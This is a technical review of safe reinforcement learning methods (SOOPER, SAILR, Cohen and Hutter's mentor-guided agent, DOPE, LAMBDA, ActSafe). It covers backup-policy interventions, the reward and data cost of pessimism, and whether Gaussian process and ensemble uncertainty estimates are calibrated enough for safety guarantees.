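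The condition on the fallback's safety cost in every state is demanding, because a fallback can be safe from the starting line but clumsy elsewhere. Suppose the fastest route goes through a narrow gap that the best policy clears but the fallback would scrape. Handing over to the fallback would incur more safety cost as the agent nears the gap, so the test may fail before the agent gets through, however good its model is. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which the fallback can always rescue the agent. A more capable fallback therefore raises the reward the agent can eventually reach.

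The budget still applies to the average total, and the agent resets before each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder settings for future work: limiting the probability of entering particular states, and learning in one long run without resets.

### Intervening without a world model

SAILR, an older algorithm, also ends an episode for the learner when a backup policy steps in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that an agent can't leave one after entering it, like a two-legged robot that has fallen over. The agent has to keep the probability of such an accident below a limit. SAILR needs only an estimate Q(s,a) of the probability of an accident if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the backup from then on, not a world model.

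The backup steps in when

Q(s,a) − Q(s,backup) > η

so the test asks how much more dangerous the proposed action is than the backup's own. If the proposed action carries an 8% risk, the backup's carries 5% and η is 0.02, the backup takes over. A limit on the risk itself would behave badly in a state where an accident is almost certain whatever the agent does, because it would block every action there. Under SAILR's rule the difference is close to zero in such a state, so the agent may try whatever it likes, including something that might save it.

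Comparing each action with the backup also avoids the problem that chance causes for SOOPER. At the good spot in the earlier example, the backup incurs no cost, so an action that leads to a cost of 5 would fail the comparison. But the comparison makes SAILR stricter, since an agent with η = 0 can't take more risk than the backup even when the backup's risk is below the limit.

When the backup takes over, the learner sees a reward of −1 and the end of the episode. Every other reward is between 0 and 1. The least dangerous action in each state always passes the test, so the learner can always avoid the penalty and continue. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy in this modified problem never triggers an intervention, which means it can later run without the backup. SOOPER has to keep its handover rule in place because its guarantee covers the exploring policy and the rule together.

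The flat penalty can steer the learner away from good plans. Suppose one route earns 6 before handing over to the fallback, which earns another 5, while a second route earns 9 without a handover. SOOPER scores the first route at 11 and chooses it. Under SAILR's penalty, the first route scores only 5, so the learner chooses the second.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the accident probability during training is at most the estimated risk of the backup from the start, plus

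(η + e)/(1 − γ)

where e allows for a Q that underestimates the backup's risk. With γ = 0.99 the division multiplies everything by 100. A threshold of η = 0.001 adds up to 0.1 to the bound, and one of 0.01 makes the bound useless, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Errors in Q matter just as much. If Q is off by at most 0.001, e is about 0.002, which adds 0.2. The backup needs to be safe only from the starting states, a much weaker demand than SOOPER's.

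The reward guarantee is weaker too. Apart from errors in training, the learned policy earns at most 2P/(1 − γ) less than the best one, where P is the probability that the backup would override the best policy. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and P = 0.1 allows a loss of 20. This bound doesn't shrink with more training unless the rule improves. SAILR can refine Q as it collects data, and Wagener and colleagues show that, among the safest rules, one built on the lowest achievable risk gives the agent the most freedom to act. Wendl and colleagues object that the theory doesn't ensure that interventions become rare.

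### A person in place of the fallback

SOOPER's fallback is a program, so SOOPER can evaluate it by running it repeatedly in the world model. A human expert is harder to simulate, but may know what to do in situations that no program was designed to handle. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which maximises the worst-case reward among its most probable world models, relies on a human mentor to choose an action whenever the agent requests one.

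The agent asks for help, so the mentor does not have to watch for trouble. Cohen and Hutter argue that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves. Unlike in SOOPER, where the agent explores and the fallback is cautious, the agent here is cautious and only the mentor tries new things.

Their setting is far more general than a CMDP. What happens next may depend on the agent's entire history, no state need ever recur, and some mistakes may be permanent. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, with no cost signal or budget. It starts with a list, possibly infinite, of worlds it might be in and a similar list of policies the mentor might be following. It gives each entry a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes the world and the mentor. The true world and the mentor's true policy must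 be on the lists.

At each step the agent decides whether to ask. It draws one world and one mentor policy at random according to its beliefs, and works out the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. Then it compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if

X > Y + Z

where Z is a fresh random number above zero. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which means that every plan it can think of might earn nothing at all.

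Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, even one the designer hasn't described or thought of. By raising β, the share of its belief that the agent takes into account, the designer can make the probability that the agent is the first to cause the event as small as they like.

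The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterward. Until the event happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so the imaginary world's probability stays a fixed fraction f of the real one's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the imaginary world among those it considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

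With w as the probability the agent gives the true world at the start, the chance of a breach is at most

(1 − β)/(f·w)

If w is 0.01 and f is 0.001, the bound gives no protection for an agent with β = 0.95, because the formula gives 5,000 and a probability can't exceed 1. Limiting the chance of a breach to 1% would require β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first raises w, and with w = 0.5 the required β falls to 0.999995. Complicated events have a small f and require still more pessimism.

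The theorem treats good and bad events alike. If nobody has ever walked down corridor B, a sufficiently pessimistic robot stays out of it until the mentor goes there. Once the mentor has done so, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer applies to it. The same is true of an accident the mentor has caused once. If the mentor always took corridor A, the robot would stay in A permanently, which is consistent with the theorems because they only require the robot to match the mentor.

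The agent may do better than the mentor, though. In one example the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer who tests whether the coin is fair will eventually become 99% sure that it isn't. Reaching that conclusion is itself an unprecedented event. For β close to 1, this is consistent with the safety theorem only if the mentor usually makes the last toss before the observer becomes sure. The theorem covers only the action that completes an event, not the actions that lead up to it. A designer therefore has to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created as well as in familiar ones.

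Nobody can run this agent as defined, except with very simple lists of worlds, because it would have to weigh every world on its list. The results on reward and on asking also hold only in the long run, with no bound on how many steps that takes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a regret bound is impossible in worlds this general, since any untried action might be a trap the agent can't escape.

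## What pessimism costs in reward and learning speed

A pessimistic agent can lose reward temporarily, because it learns more slowly, or permanently, because it never tries the best policy. The corridor robot that won't enter B loses 0.2 in every episode. Theorems for DOPE, ActSafe and SOOPER show that the loss per episode eventually becomes small, but they don't show how long that takes on an ordinary problem. Theory does quantify the loss from strict safety on the hardest problems, and experiments measure the algorithms' losses on easier ones.

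### The price on the hardest problems

Suppose that an agent has estimated the cost of every policy, and that each estimate may be off by e. An agent that may exceed its budget slightly can pick the best policy whose estimate is within the budget d, and the true cost is then at most d + e. An agent whose policy must really be safe has to aim for d − e instead. It can get there by following the safest policy part of the time. If the safest policy costs ζ (zeta) less than the budget, following it in a share e/ζ of episodes lowers the average cost by e. In the worst case the agent earns nothing in those episodes and would otherwise have earned the maximum, H. Its average loss per episode is then

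H · e/ζ

To keep this loss below ε, the agent has to shrink e to εζ/H. If it may exceed the budget by ε, it only needs to shrink e to ε. Errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so strict safety takes about (H/ζ)² times as much data as allowing that violation.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that no method can avoid this factor on the hardest problems. Their agent can query a simulator at any state and action, and it discounts future rewards by γ, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. If the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, the agent needs about as many samples as it would without a constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, the agent needs 1/[(1 − γ)ζ]² times as many, and their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

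That agent can make mistakes in the simulator, since only its final policy has to be safe. DOPE has to be safe throughout, and its regret bound contains the factor H/(d − d_b), which is 2.5 in the streaming problem. Because the average loss per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, a regret bound 2.5 times as large means 6.25 times as many episodes for the same average loss. By comparison, (H/ζ)² is 4, because the safest policy in that problem never uses the fast service and ζ is therefore the whole budget of 5. The comparison is rough because the two settings differ, but DOPE's dependence on the margin has the right form. Its factor is somewhat larger because its baseline isn't the safest policy.

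The factor (H/ζ)² grows quickly when the budget is tight. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, an episode has 1,000 steps and the usual budget is a cost of 25. No policy can be more than 25 below that budget, so the factor is at least 1,600. But a factor of 1,600 describes a problem in which one more unit of budget adds 40 units of reward, whereas a robot that drives around an obstacle instead of through it usually loses only a few steps. If one more unit of budget adds only v units of reward, aiming e below the budget loses about v·e. The reward lost to pessimism therefore depends on how much reward extra budget would add, as well as on how uncertain the agent is.

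### Waiting on the baseline

Bura and colleagues measured how pessimism affects reward and learning speed on three small problems, averaging 20 runs of each algorithm. They compared DOPE with OptCMDP, which is optimistic about cost, and OptPess-LP, which has wider safety intervals than DOPE. They wrote the code for OptCMDP and OptPess-LP themselves because earlier papers had offered only theorems, and they used the published intervals without scaling them.

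In the three-state problem the states form a circle. At each of 6 steps the agent either moves to the next state, for no reward and no cost, or stays, for a reward equal to the state's number and a cost of 1. The budget is 3. (The state number is presumably a reward, although the paper calls it a cost to minimise, because minimising it would make an agent that always moved both safe and optimal.) From state 1 the best plan is to move to state 3 and stay there three times, which earns 9. A baseline with a cost of 0.6 earns at most 1.8, so each episode on the baseline earns at least 7.2 less than the best plan.

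The streaming problem is the one described earlier. In the third problem, a shop stocks up to 6 items and decides each day for a week how many to buy. It maximises revenue but has to keep its expected spending on purchases and storage within a budget.

OptCMDP learned fastest in the streaming problem and had lower reward regret than DOPE in the shop, but it broke the constraint in all three problems. Bura and colleagues call its violations large in the three-state problem and significant in the streaming one. In the shop, its total violation grew more slowly than the number of episodes, as its theorem predicts. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then flattened towards square-root growth. OptPess-LP's regret took much longer to flatten in the three-state problem and hadn't reached square-root growth by the end of the runs in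 the other two.

The width of the intervals explains much of the gap between the two safe algorithms. One example is the three-state problem with a million planned episodes, δ = 0.05, and a baseline that moves to state 3 and stays there for one step with probability 0.6. With the published half-widths, this baseline passes DOPE's safety test after about 9,500 episodes, whereas OptPess-LP would keep running it for about 350,000. Each of these episodes loses 7.2 in reward, so the total loss is about 68,000 for DOPE and 2.5 million for OptPess-LP.

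The gap is so large because every move in this problem is deterministic, which narrows DOPE's intervals quickly but does not affect OptPess-LP's.

Bura and colleagues attribute OptPess-LP's poor results to a reward bonus that is too weak to balance its pessimism, and DOPE's success to its second kind of optimism, the choice of a favourable model. Their experiments can't confirm this, because DOPE also has narrower intervals and they did not test OptPess-LP with those intervals. The three-state tests also included AlwaysSafe, an earlier heuristic that chooses a favourable model and tightens the constraint but adds no reward bonus. Both of its variants kept losing reward at a steady rate. This is consistent with the view that a pessimistic agent needs a bonus, although AlwaysSafe also differs from DOPE in how it tightens the constraint.

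DOPE may run its baseline policy for longer than necessary. A formula fixes the number of baseline episodes in advance, and in the shop the regret curve bends at the point where the formula has DOPE switch away from the baseline. The safety proof requires only that the planning problem have a solution, which the agent could check before every episode.

These experiments don't test DOPE on tight budgets. In all three problems, the budget is half the episode length and the baseline's cost is 10% or 20% of the budget (the paper gives different figures in different places). The factor H/(d − d_b) is therefore between 2.2 and 2.5. With a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps, it would be at least 40.

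### Six robot tasks with a camera

The early results for learned world models looked much better. In 2022 As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. They trained it five times on each task, for one or two million steps per run. Their table gives rewards relative to those of PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, so a reward of 1 means that the agent did as well as PPO at the end of its training. CPO is an older safe-learning method without a world model. The costs below are LAMBDA's, and the budget is 25.

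| Task | Cost after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training | LAMBDA's reward (PPO = 1) | CPO's reward (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 | 5.40 | −0.72 |

After training, LAMBDA was the only method within the budget on all six tasks, and CPO exceeded it on all six. LAMBDA's reward averaged 1.53 times PPO's, against 0.70 for CPO. LAMBDA's lead comes from one task, DoggoGoal1, which has a four-legged robot. LAMBDA earned 5.9 there and PPO only about 1.1, a ratio of 5.4. Over the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and CPO 0.98.

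LAMBDA also worked from camera images alone, while the methods it was compared with had a simulated distance sensor that can detect things through objects. But LAMBDA trained on millions of steps per episode in its world model, and the other methods learned only from real steps. Because the methods differ this much, the comparison is better evidence about world models than about pessimism.

As and colleagues also trained LAMBDA without the constraint, which gives a better measure of the constraint's effect on reward. This version earned no more than the safe version on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. They name DoggoGoal1 and PointGoal2 as exceptions, although elsewhere they call the two versions similar on PointGoal2. On most of these tasks, the constraint reduced final reward very little, as one would expect if driving around obstacles loses little reward.

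LAMBDA earned only a fifth of PPO's reward on PointPush1, but pessimism was not the cause, since the version without the constraint failed as well. As and colleagues suspected that the box was hiding the goal from the robot's camera. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task within the budget.

They also replaced the highest reward and highest cost among five sampled models with the average over the five. This version was generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed on PointButton1. The result supports treating uncertainty explicitly, but the change removed both the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone.

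LAMBDA's pessimism produced safe final policies with little loss of performance, but LAMBDA did not stay safe while learning. During training, its safety cost exceeded the budget on five of the six tasks, at 34 to 46 per 1,000 steps. The small loss therefore doesn't include any performance it would have given up to stay safe throughout training.

### Paying for safety from the first episode

As, Sukhija and colleagues tested ActSafe more directly on two control problems small enough for a Gaussian process. One is to swing up a pendulum without exceeding an angular speed of 6, with a budget of zero. The other is to swing up a pole on a cart that should stay near the centre of its track. Each agent first explored for ten episodes without reward, then used its learned model to plan the swing-up. The comparison included a version of ActSafe that planned only in the average model, and OPAX, an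 algorithm that explores wherever its model is uncertain and ignores safety.

ActSafe incurred no safety cost during exploration, while OPAX and the version that plans in the average model both incurred some. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than either. The average-model version differs from ActSafe only in its lack of pessimism, so the reward gap between those two after ten episodes is due to pessimism. Part of the gap to OPAX may also come from the speed limit itself. Ten episodes are too few to show whether either gap would close.

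For the camera tasks, As, Sukhija and colleagues trained each algorithm for five million steps with ten random seeds. The budget didn't apply for the first 200,000 steps. After that, ActSafe exceeded the budget far less than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. The pattern was the same on the four-legged robot, but the difference in reward was somewhat larger. This is one of the fairer comparisons, because both algorithms had the same kind of world model, the same initial data and the same number of training updates per step. The ActSafe and LAMBDA papers also share authors, who had little reason to run LAMBDA badly.

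Some of the lost reward comes from the log barrier that ActSafe uses in place of LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, rather than from pessimism about the model. When As, Sukhija and colleagues put LAMBDA's method into ActSafe, it exceeded the budget during learning. With the log barrier, it stayed within the budget but earned slightly less reward. They report that CERL, which uses the same barrier, also had notably fewer violations than algorithms with other solvers.

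One can work out roughly what the barrier costs. Suppose that each extra unit of cost earns the agent v units of reward near the budget. The agent maximises its reward plus η·log(d − C), where C is its worst-case cost, so it settles where the two pushes balance:

v = η/(d − C), or d − C = η/v

The agent stays η/v below the budget and loses v · η/v = η in reward, whatever v is. With η = 1 and v = 0.5, it stops 2 units short and loses 1 unit of reward. The designer can reduce this loss only by lowering η, which lets the policy come closer to the budget, and not by collecting more data.

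Another test imitates the move from a simulator to the real world. The robot practised a goal-reaching task for 300,000 steps, and then its motors and the floor's friction changed. Versions of ActSafe without the barrier or without pessimism didn't always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes lowered the reward here too, and As, Sukhija and colleagues describe a trade-off between the simulator's accuracy and how pessimistic the agent needs to be.

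### A bonus or a separate phase

An agent can recover the reward and learning speed it loses to pessimism by adding a bonus to its reward, as DOPE and SOOPER do, or by first exploring without regard to reward, as ActSafe does. ActSafe tests the value of exploration on three Safety-Gym tasks with most of the guidance removed from the reward. In the button task, for instance, the robot normally earns reward for getting closer to the button, but in the new version it earns reward only within 0.1 of it.

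ActSafe did much better on all three tasks than a greedy agent that pursued only this sparse reward, and it violated the constraint once, in the goal-reaching task. Finding a reward by chance can take a long time, especially if the agent isn't allowed to go everywhere. But the greedy agent had neither a separate exploration phase nor an exploration bonus, so the test can't show whether the phase works better than the bonus.

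The pole on a cart comes closer to doing so. In a sparse version the agent earns reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle, and it pays for large actions. As, Sukhija and colleagues compared four ways to explore:

| How the agent explores | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate phase without reward (ActSafe) | Best policy |
| Reward plus a bonus for model uncertainty | Useful policy, but worse than ActSafe's |
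| Random actions at first | No useful policy |
| Reward only | No useful policy |

The random explorer didn't have to be safe at first, but it still learned a model that was too poor for it to do well. Unsafe data are therefore not automatically more informative than safe data.

In a further run, ActSafe could solve the task after a million steps of pure exploration, while OPAX, which was free to go anywhere, needed 1.25 million. The safety limit kept ActSafe in the part of the environment where the rewards were, so it had less to explore.

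A separate exploration phase is easiest to justify when reward is sparse, because an agent that ignores reward loses nothing if it would not have found any. The phase gives up more when rewards are visible from the start. In Wachi and Sui's rover test, fully expanding the safe region before pursuing reward earned less than doing both at once. The loss also matters less the longer the agent runs, since a phase of one million steps takes up a fifth of a run of five million steps but only a fiftieth of a run of 50 million.

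Wendl and colleagues object that a separate phase requires the agent to train an extra policy unrelated to its task. SOOPER's bonus avoids this, but the main experiments compare SOOPER with SAILR and two general methods for constrained problems, not with ActSafe. The only direct comparison between a bonus and a separate phase is therefore on the cart-pole task, which suits the separate phase, and there the separate phase did better.

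### Improving on a policy that already works

The 2026 SOOPER experiments instead start every agent with a cautious policy that performs the task safely but poorly, then test how much it can improve without exceeding the cost budget. Wendl and colleagues trained these policies in simulations with slightly wrong dynamics and then let each algorithm continue training under the true dynamics, on five tasks with five random seeds each. They recorded the highest cost at any point in training, which is a stricter measure than the final policy's cost.

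The general methods were CRPO and a primal-dual algorithm, which raises and lowers a penalty on cost. Neither guarantees safety during learning, but an engineer might well choose one of them to fine-tune an existing policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as every other method that stayed within the budget on that task.

Under that condition, an algorithm that breaks the constraint on a task is left out of the comparison there, so the claim doesn't rule out that an unsafe algorithm earned more reward. The comparison among the safe learners is fair because they all start from the same policy. SAILR is the most informative of the rivals because it also has a backup policy. Its weaker result is consistent with the earlier example, in which its flat penalty for a handover steered the learner away from a good plan, but the experiment doesn't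 isolate that cause.

In one test, Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policy on two million recorded steps from PointGoal1, with a penalty for uncertainty like MOPO's. SOOPER then improved on that policy while staying within the budget, and it outperformed all the methods it was compared with. In another test, the agent had to swing up the pole on a cart using only three small grey images at a time. SOOPER again kept to the budget, and its reward came close to the best achievable. On that task pessimism seems to have reduced the final reward only slightly, perhaps because the network that processes the images had already learned which features matter when the cautious policy was trained.

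The last test used a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller acted 60 times a second, and both the steering and the position measurements arrived with a delay. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned from real drives in five runs. It roughly doubled the reward and met the constraint throughout.

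Doubling the reward is a good result for a learner that was never allowed to exceed its constraint budget. But the doubling is relative to the starting policy, so a more cautious starting policy would have made the gain look larger. Measuring how much pessimism reduced performance would require comparing the learner with one that has a perfect model and the same constraint, or with an unconstrained learner that is allowed to crash the car.

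## Whether the model's uncertainty estimates can be trusted

The theorems for DOPE, ActSafe and SOOPER assume that the true world lies in the confidence set. When an agent can count its visits, Hoeffding's inequality justifies that assumption. The justification is weaker for Gaussian processes and neural networks. The damage from a wrong interval depends on whether the agent uses the interval as a bonus or a penalty.

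### What calibration requires

A model is calibrated if its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of true values should lie within one σ of the prediction and 95% within two. Safety theorems need a stronger guarantee. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval μ ± βσ contains the true value at every point x and every time.

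The interval has to hold for every x because the agent searches over many policies. Suppose it considers 1,000 policies and each cost interval holds with 95% probability. The true cost then lies above the interval for about 25 of them. Those policies pass the budget test too easily, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the search tends to find and exploit such errors.

Intervals with good average coverage can also have bad coverage in the states that matter most. If they contain the true value 96% of the time in 990 ordinary states and never in 10 states beside a drop, the overall rate is still 95%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about rare safety-critical cases, and recommends measuring coverage at each step of a simulated run, since small errors feed into later predictions.

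The ranking and scale of σ both matter, and a model can get one right without the other. The ranking is good if σ is larger where the error is larger, and the scale is good if σ is the right size.

### Too narrow or too wide

The corridor robot example illustrates the effect of each kind of error. Corridor A has a reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and a cost of 0.20 ± 0.05, corridor B has a reward of 0.8 ± 0.6 and a cost of 0.3 ± 0.5, and the cost budget is 0.6.

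Suppose the model's uncertainty estimate for B's reward is too small, at ±0.1. B's best case would be 0.9, below A's 1.1, so an optimistic robot would never try B. If B's true reward is 1.2 and A's is 1.0, the robot loses 0.2 in every episode, or 200 over a thousand episodes, but it damages nothing.

If the model instead understates its uncertainty about B's cost and reports ±0.2, the worst case is 0.5 and B passes the safety test. If B's true cost is 0.7, every trip exceeds the budget by 0.1. After three trips, the average has risen to 0.47 and the worst case is 0.62, so the robot stops entering B. The overrun is small if the cost is wasted energy, but if the cost stands for a fall down a staircase, the first trip may disable the robot before it can correct its estimate.

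When an exploration bonus is based on intervals that are too wide, the agent wastes visits on worse options. In the earlier example, with a half-width of 1/√n, an optimistic agent took about 100 tries to give up an option that was worse by 0.2. With intervals three times as wide, it needs 900 tries, which adds 160 to its losses.

Uncertainty estimates that are too wide can stop the agent from exploring when they are used as a penalty. The entrance to B has a cost of 0.25 ± 0.2. If the model doubles all its cost intervals, the worst-case cost of the entrance is 0.65, which is over the limit, so the robot can't make even the short visits that would narrow the interval. A's worst-case cost is 0.30, which is still allowed, so the robot stays there permanently.

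Too much caution can cause harm if the agent switches to an unreliable fallback policy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compared several learned filters that switch to a learned safe policy when they predict danger. One filter switched so often that it took the safe policy into states unlike those it was trained on, and it broke the safety limit in 22% of trials, compared with 2% for another filter.

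If σ is ten times too small everywhere, making the exploration bonus's weight ten times larger gives the same plan as a correctly scaled σ, and a designer can find that weight by watching the reward. A larger weight would also correct the safety penalty, but the designer would find it by watching the agent come to harm. Exploration can therefore work as long as σ ranks uncertainty well, while safety needs σ to have the right scale from the start.

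### The smoothness bound that nobody knows

A Gaussian process computes σ from a kernel, a function that states how strongly the values at two points should resemble each other. Take one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1. At a point whose value has correlation ρ with the measured one, the formula reduces to

σ² = 1 − ρ²/1.01

so σ is 0.45 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.87 at ρ = 0.5. The measured value doesn't appear in the formula. If the real function is much rougher than the kernel assumes, surprising measurements move the average but leave σ as small as before.

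The multiplier β has to make up for this. In versions of the interval with proven guarantees, β is at least B, an upper bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how large and how wiggly the function is with respect to the kernel. The safety proofs for SafeOpt and its relatives rely on B, as do the theorems about smooth dynamics that ActSafe and SOOPER use.

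Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a value for B. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that finite data generally yield only an underestimate of the norm. Many functions pass through the same points, and a Gaussian process returns the one with the smallest norm. The real function may have a larger norm, for example if it spikes between two measurements.

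According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they know of sets β by hand, usually to 2, 3 or 4. The drone tuning and the SafeMDP rover described earlier both used a hand-set β of 2, so the theorems don't cover those runs.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left its interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions. Part of the reason is that all the data came from one quarter of the range they checked. Far from the data, the prediction returns to 0 with σ = 1, so β = 2 gives an interval from −2 to 2, but a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10.

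They then ran SafeOpt itself with different settings, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The correct norm bound was 10. LoSBO, in the last column, is one of their proposed fixes.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Runs with a safety violation | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, on the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
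| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

A bound set at a quarter of the correct value performs better than the correct one and breaks the limit in fewer than one run in a hundred, so an engineer who tried it on a few examples would probably keep it. On one function, however, it breaks the limit in more than one run in eight. Doubling the correct bound as a precaution stops two thirds of the runs before they begin.

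A wrong kernel can undo even a correct bound. When the kernel assumed that the function changed four times more slowly than it did, runs broke the limit again, in 943 of 10,000 cases on the worst function. (The paper also gives an average of 12.57% over all functions, which can't be right if the worst is 9.43%.)

LoSBO takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. It keeps SafeOpt's limit L on how fast the function changes and adds the assumption that measurement noise never exceeds E. After measuring y at x, it counts x′ as safe if

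y − E − L·dist(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is again the safety threshold. On the dial from the earlier example, with E = 0.05, this rule certifies the same settings as SafeOpt's, those within two notches. If both assumptions hold, this guarantee is certain, not just highly probable. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so the designer may tune β freely. LoSBO has no theorem about exploration, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases, though they never saw it happen.

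One objection is that nobody knows L either. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) agrees that finding a bound isn't trivial. If the dial's true slope were 0.2 per notch, a setting that LoSBO classifies as safe could have a response of 0.35. LoSBO's good results in the table come from runs that used the true slope plus 10%, computed from the function itself. Fiedler and colleagues reply that a limit on how fast something changes has a physical meaning, unlike the norm, so an engineer can check it against experience. That seems right, and it makes L the better assumption, but they concede that L can't be estimated from data beforehand, because collecting the data would already have to be safe.

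Other repairs try to learn the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data region by region, so that the agent can be bolder where the function looks smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates it and proves that its algorithm is safe, under assumptions of its own. New methods such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still start from a known norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, as long as safety depends on a bound on the norm, nobody can ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. The applications to drones and racing cars went well, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* allows that heuristics may produce usefully cautious behaviour, but the safety proof does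 not cover them.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Neural networks have no kernel, and an ensemble's σ comes only from disagreement between its members. The case for ensembles is largely empirical. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the de facto standard because they beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent comparisons. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, uses disagreement between ensemble members to flag unfamiliar inputs, but the paper notes that the scale of that disagreement depends on the task.

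*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, though, that nothing in the method checks how far an input is from the training data. If the members have converged to similar solutions, they give a narrow interval around a shared mistake. Suppose five networks learn a car's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed, from drives at speeds near 1. The curve is almost straight over that small range, and all five networks extend the line. At a speed of 3 they predict between 4.9 and 5.1, but the true distance is 9. Their average is off by about 4, even though each network is within about 0.1 of that average.

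Something similar happens with real networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that, in networks that make predictions on graphs, independently trained ensemble members converged to nearly the same function. They kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and the errors grew. Using an ensemble then improved the standard score for probabilistic predictions by less than 3%. The paper calls this epistemic collapse and notes that it differs sharply from results in classic deep learning settings. It may therefore not carry over to world models.

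The most direct evidence on world models comes from Singh (2026), *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, which tested the five-member ensemble of the uncertainty-aware robotic world model mentioned earlier, the one that penalises uncertain transitions when training robots offline. The test data were ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot walking. The ensemble's disagreement ranked its errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 simulated steps, where 1 would be a perfect match. But σ was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors lay within one σ, against 68% for a calibrated model. If the errors followed a bell curve, σ would have to be about 17 times larger to be calibrated.

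Singh traces the gap to several causes. The five members share most of their network, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. The code also feeds the average prediction back to all five members after every step. Suppose the members drift sideways at rates that differ by about a centimetre per step. If each continued from its own prediction, they would be about a metre apart after 100 steps. Because the code returns them to the average, they never get more than about a centimetre apart, while the error of the average keeps growing. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%, which is still less than half of what it should be.

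MOPO penalizes uncertainty at every step, and SOOPER uses a similar penalty, so both need σ to be right only one step ahead. The 100-step figure therefore overstates the problem for them. But in every ensemble Singh measured, the error was larger than σ implied even after one step. A larger penalty weight could correct for σ being too small by a constant factor, and Singh trained no policy, so the study can't show how much the wrong scale affects behaviour. It covers one robot, one gait and a tiny dataset. It also can't rule out that the released model was trained on the test recordings, in which case its error on new data could be worse.

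These studies indicate that, without further checks, using an ensemble doesn't justify assuming that the true dynamics lie in the confidence set. An ensemble of five networks can be a good guide to where the model is weak without giving a usable bound on its error.

### Correcting the scale with held-out data

If the ranking is good, a natural fix is to correct only the scale, using data the model hasn't seen. Singh fitted one correction factor for each simulation depth on nine recordings and tested it on the tenth. This restored coverage at one σ but not at two, and safety depends on the rarer, larger errors. Results were mixed for models that had never seen the test recordings.

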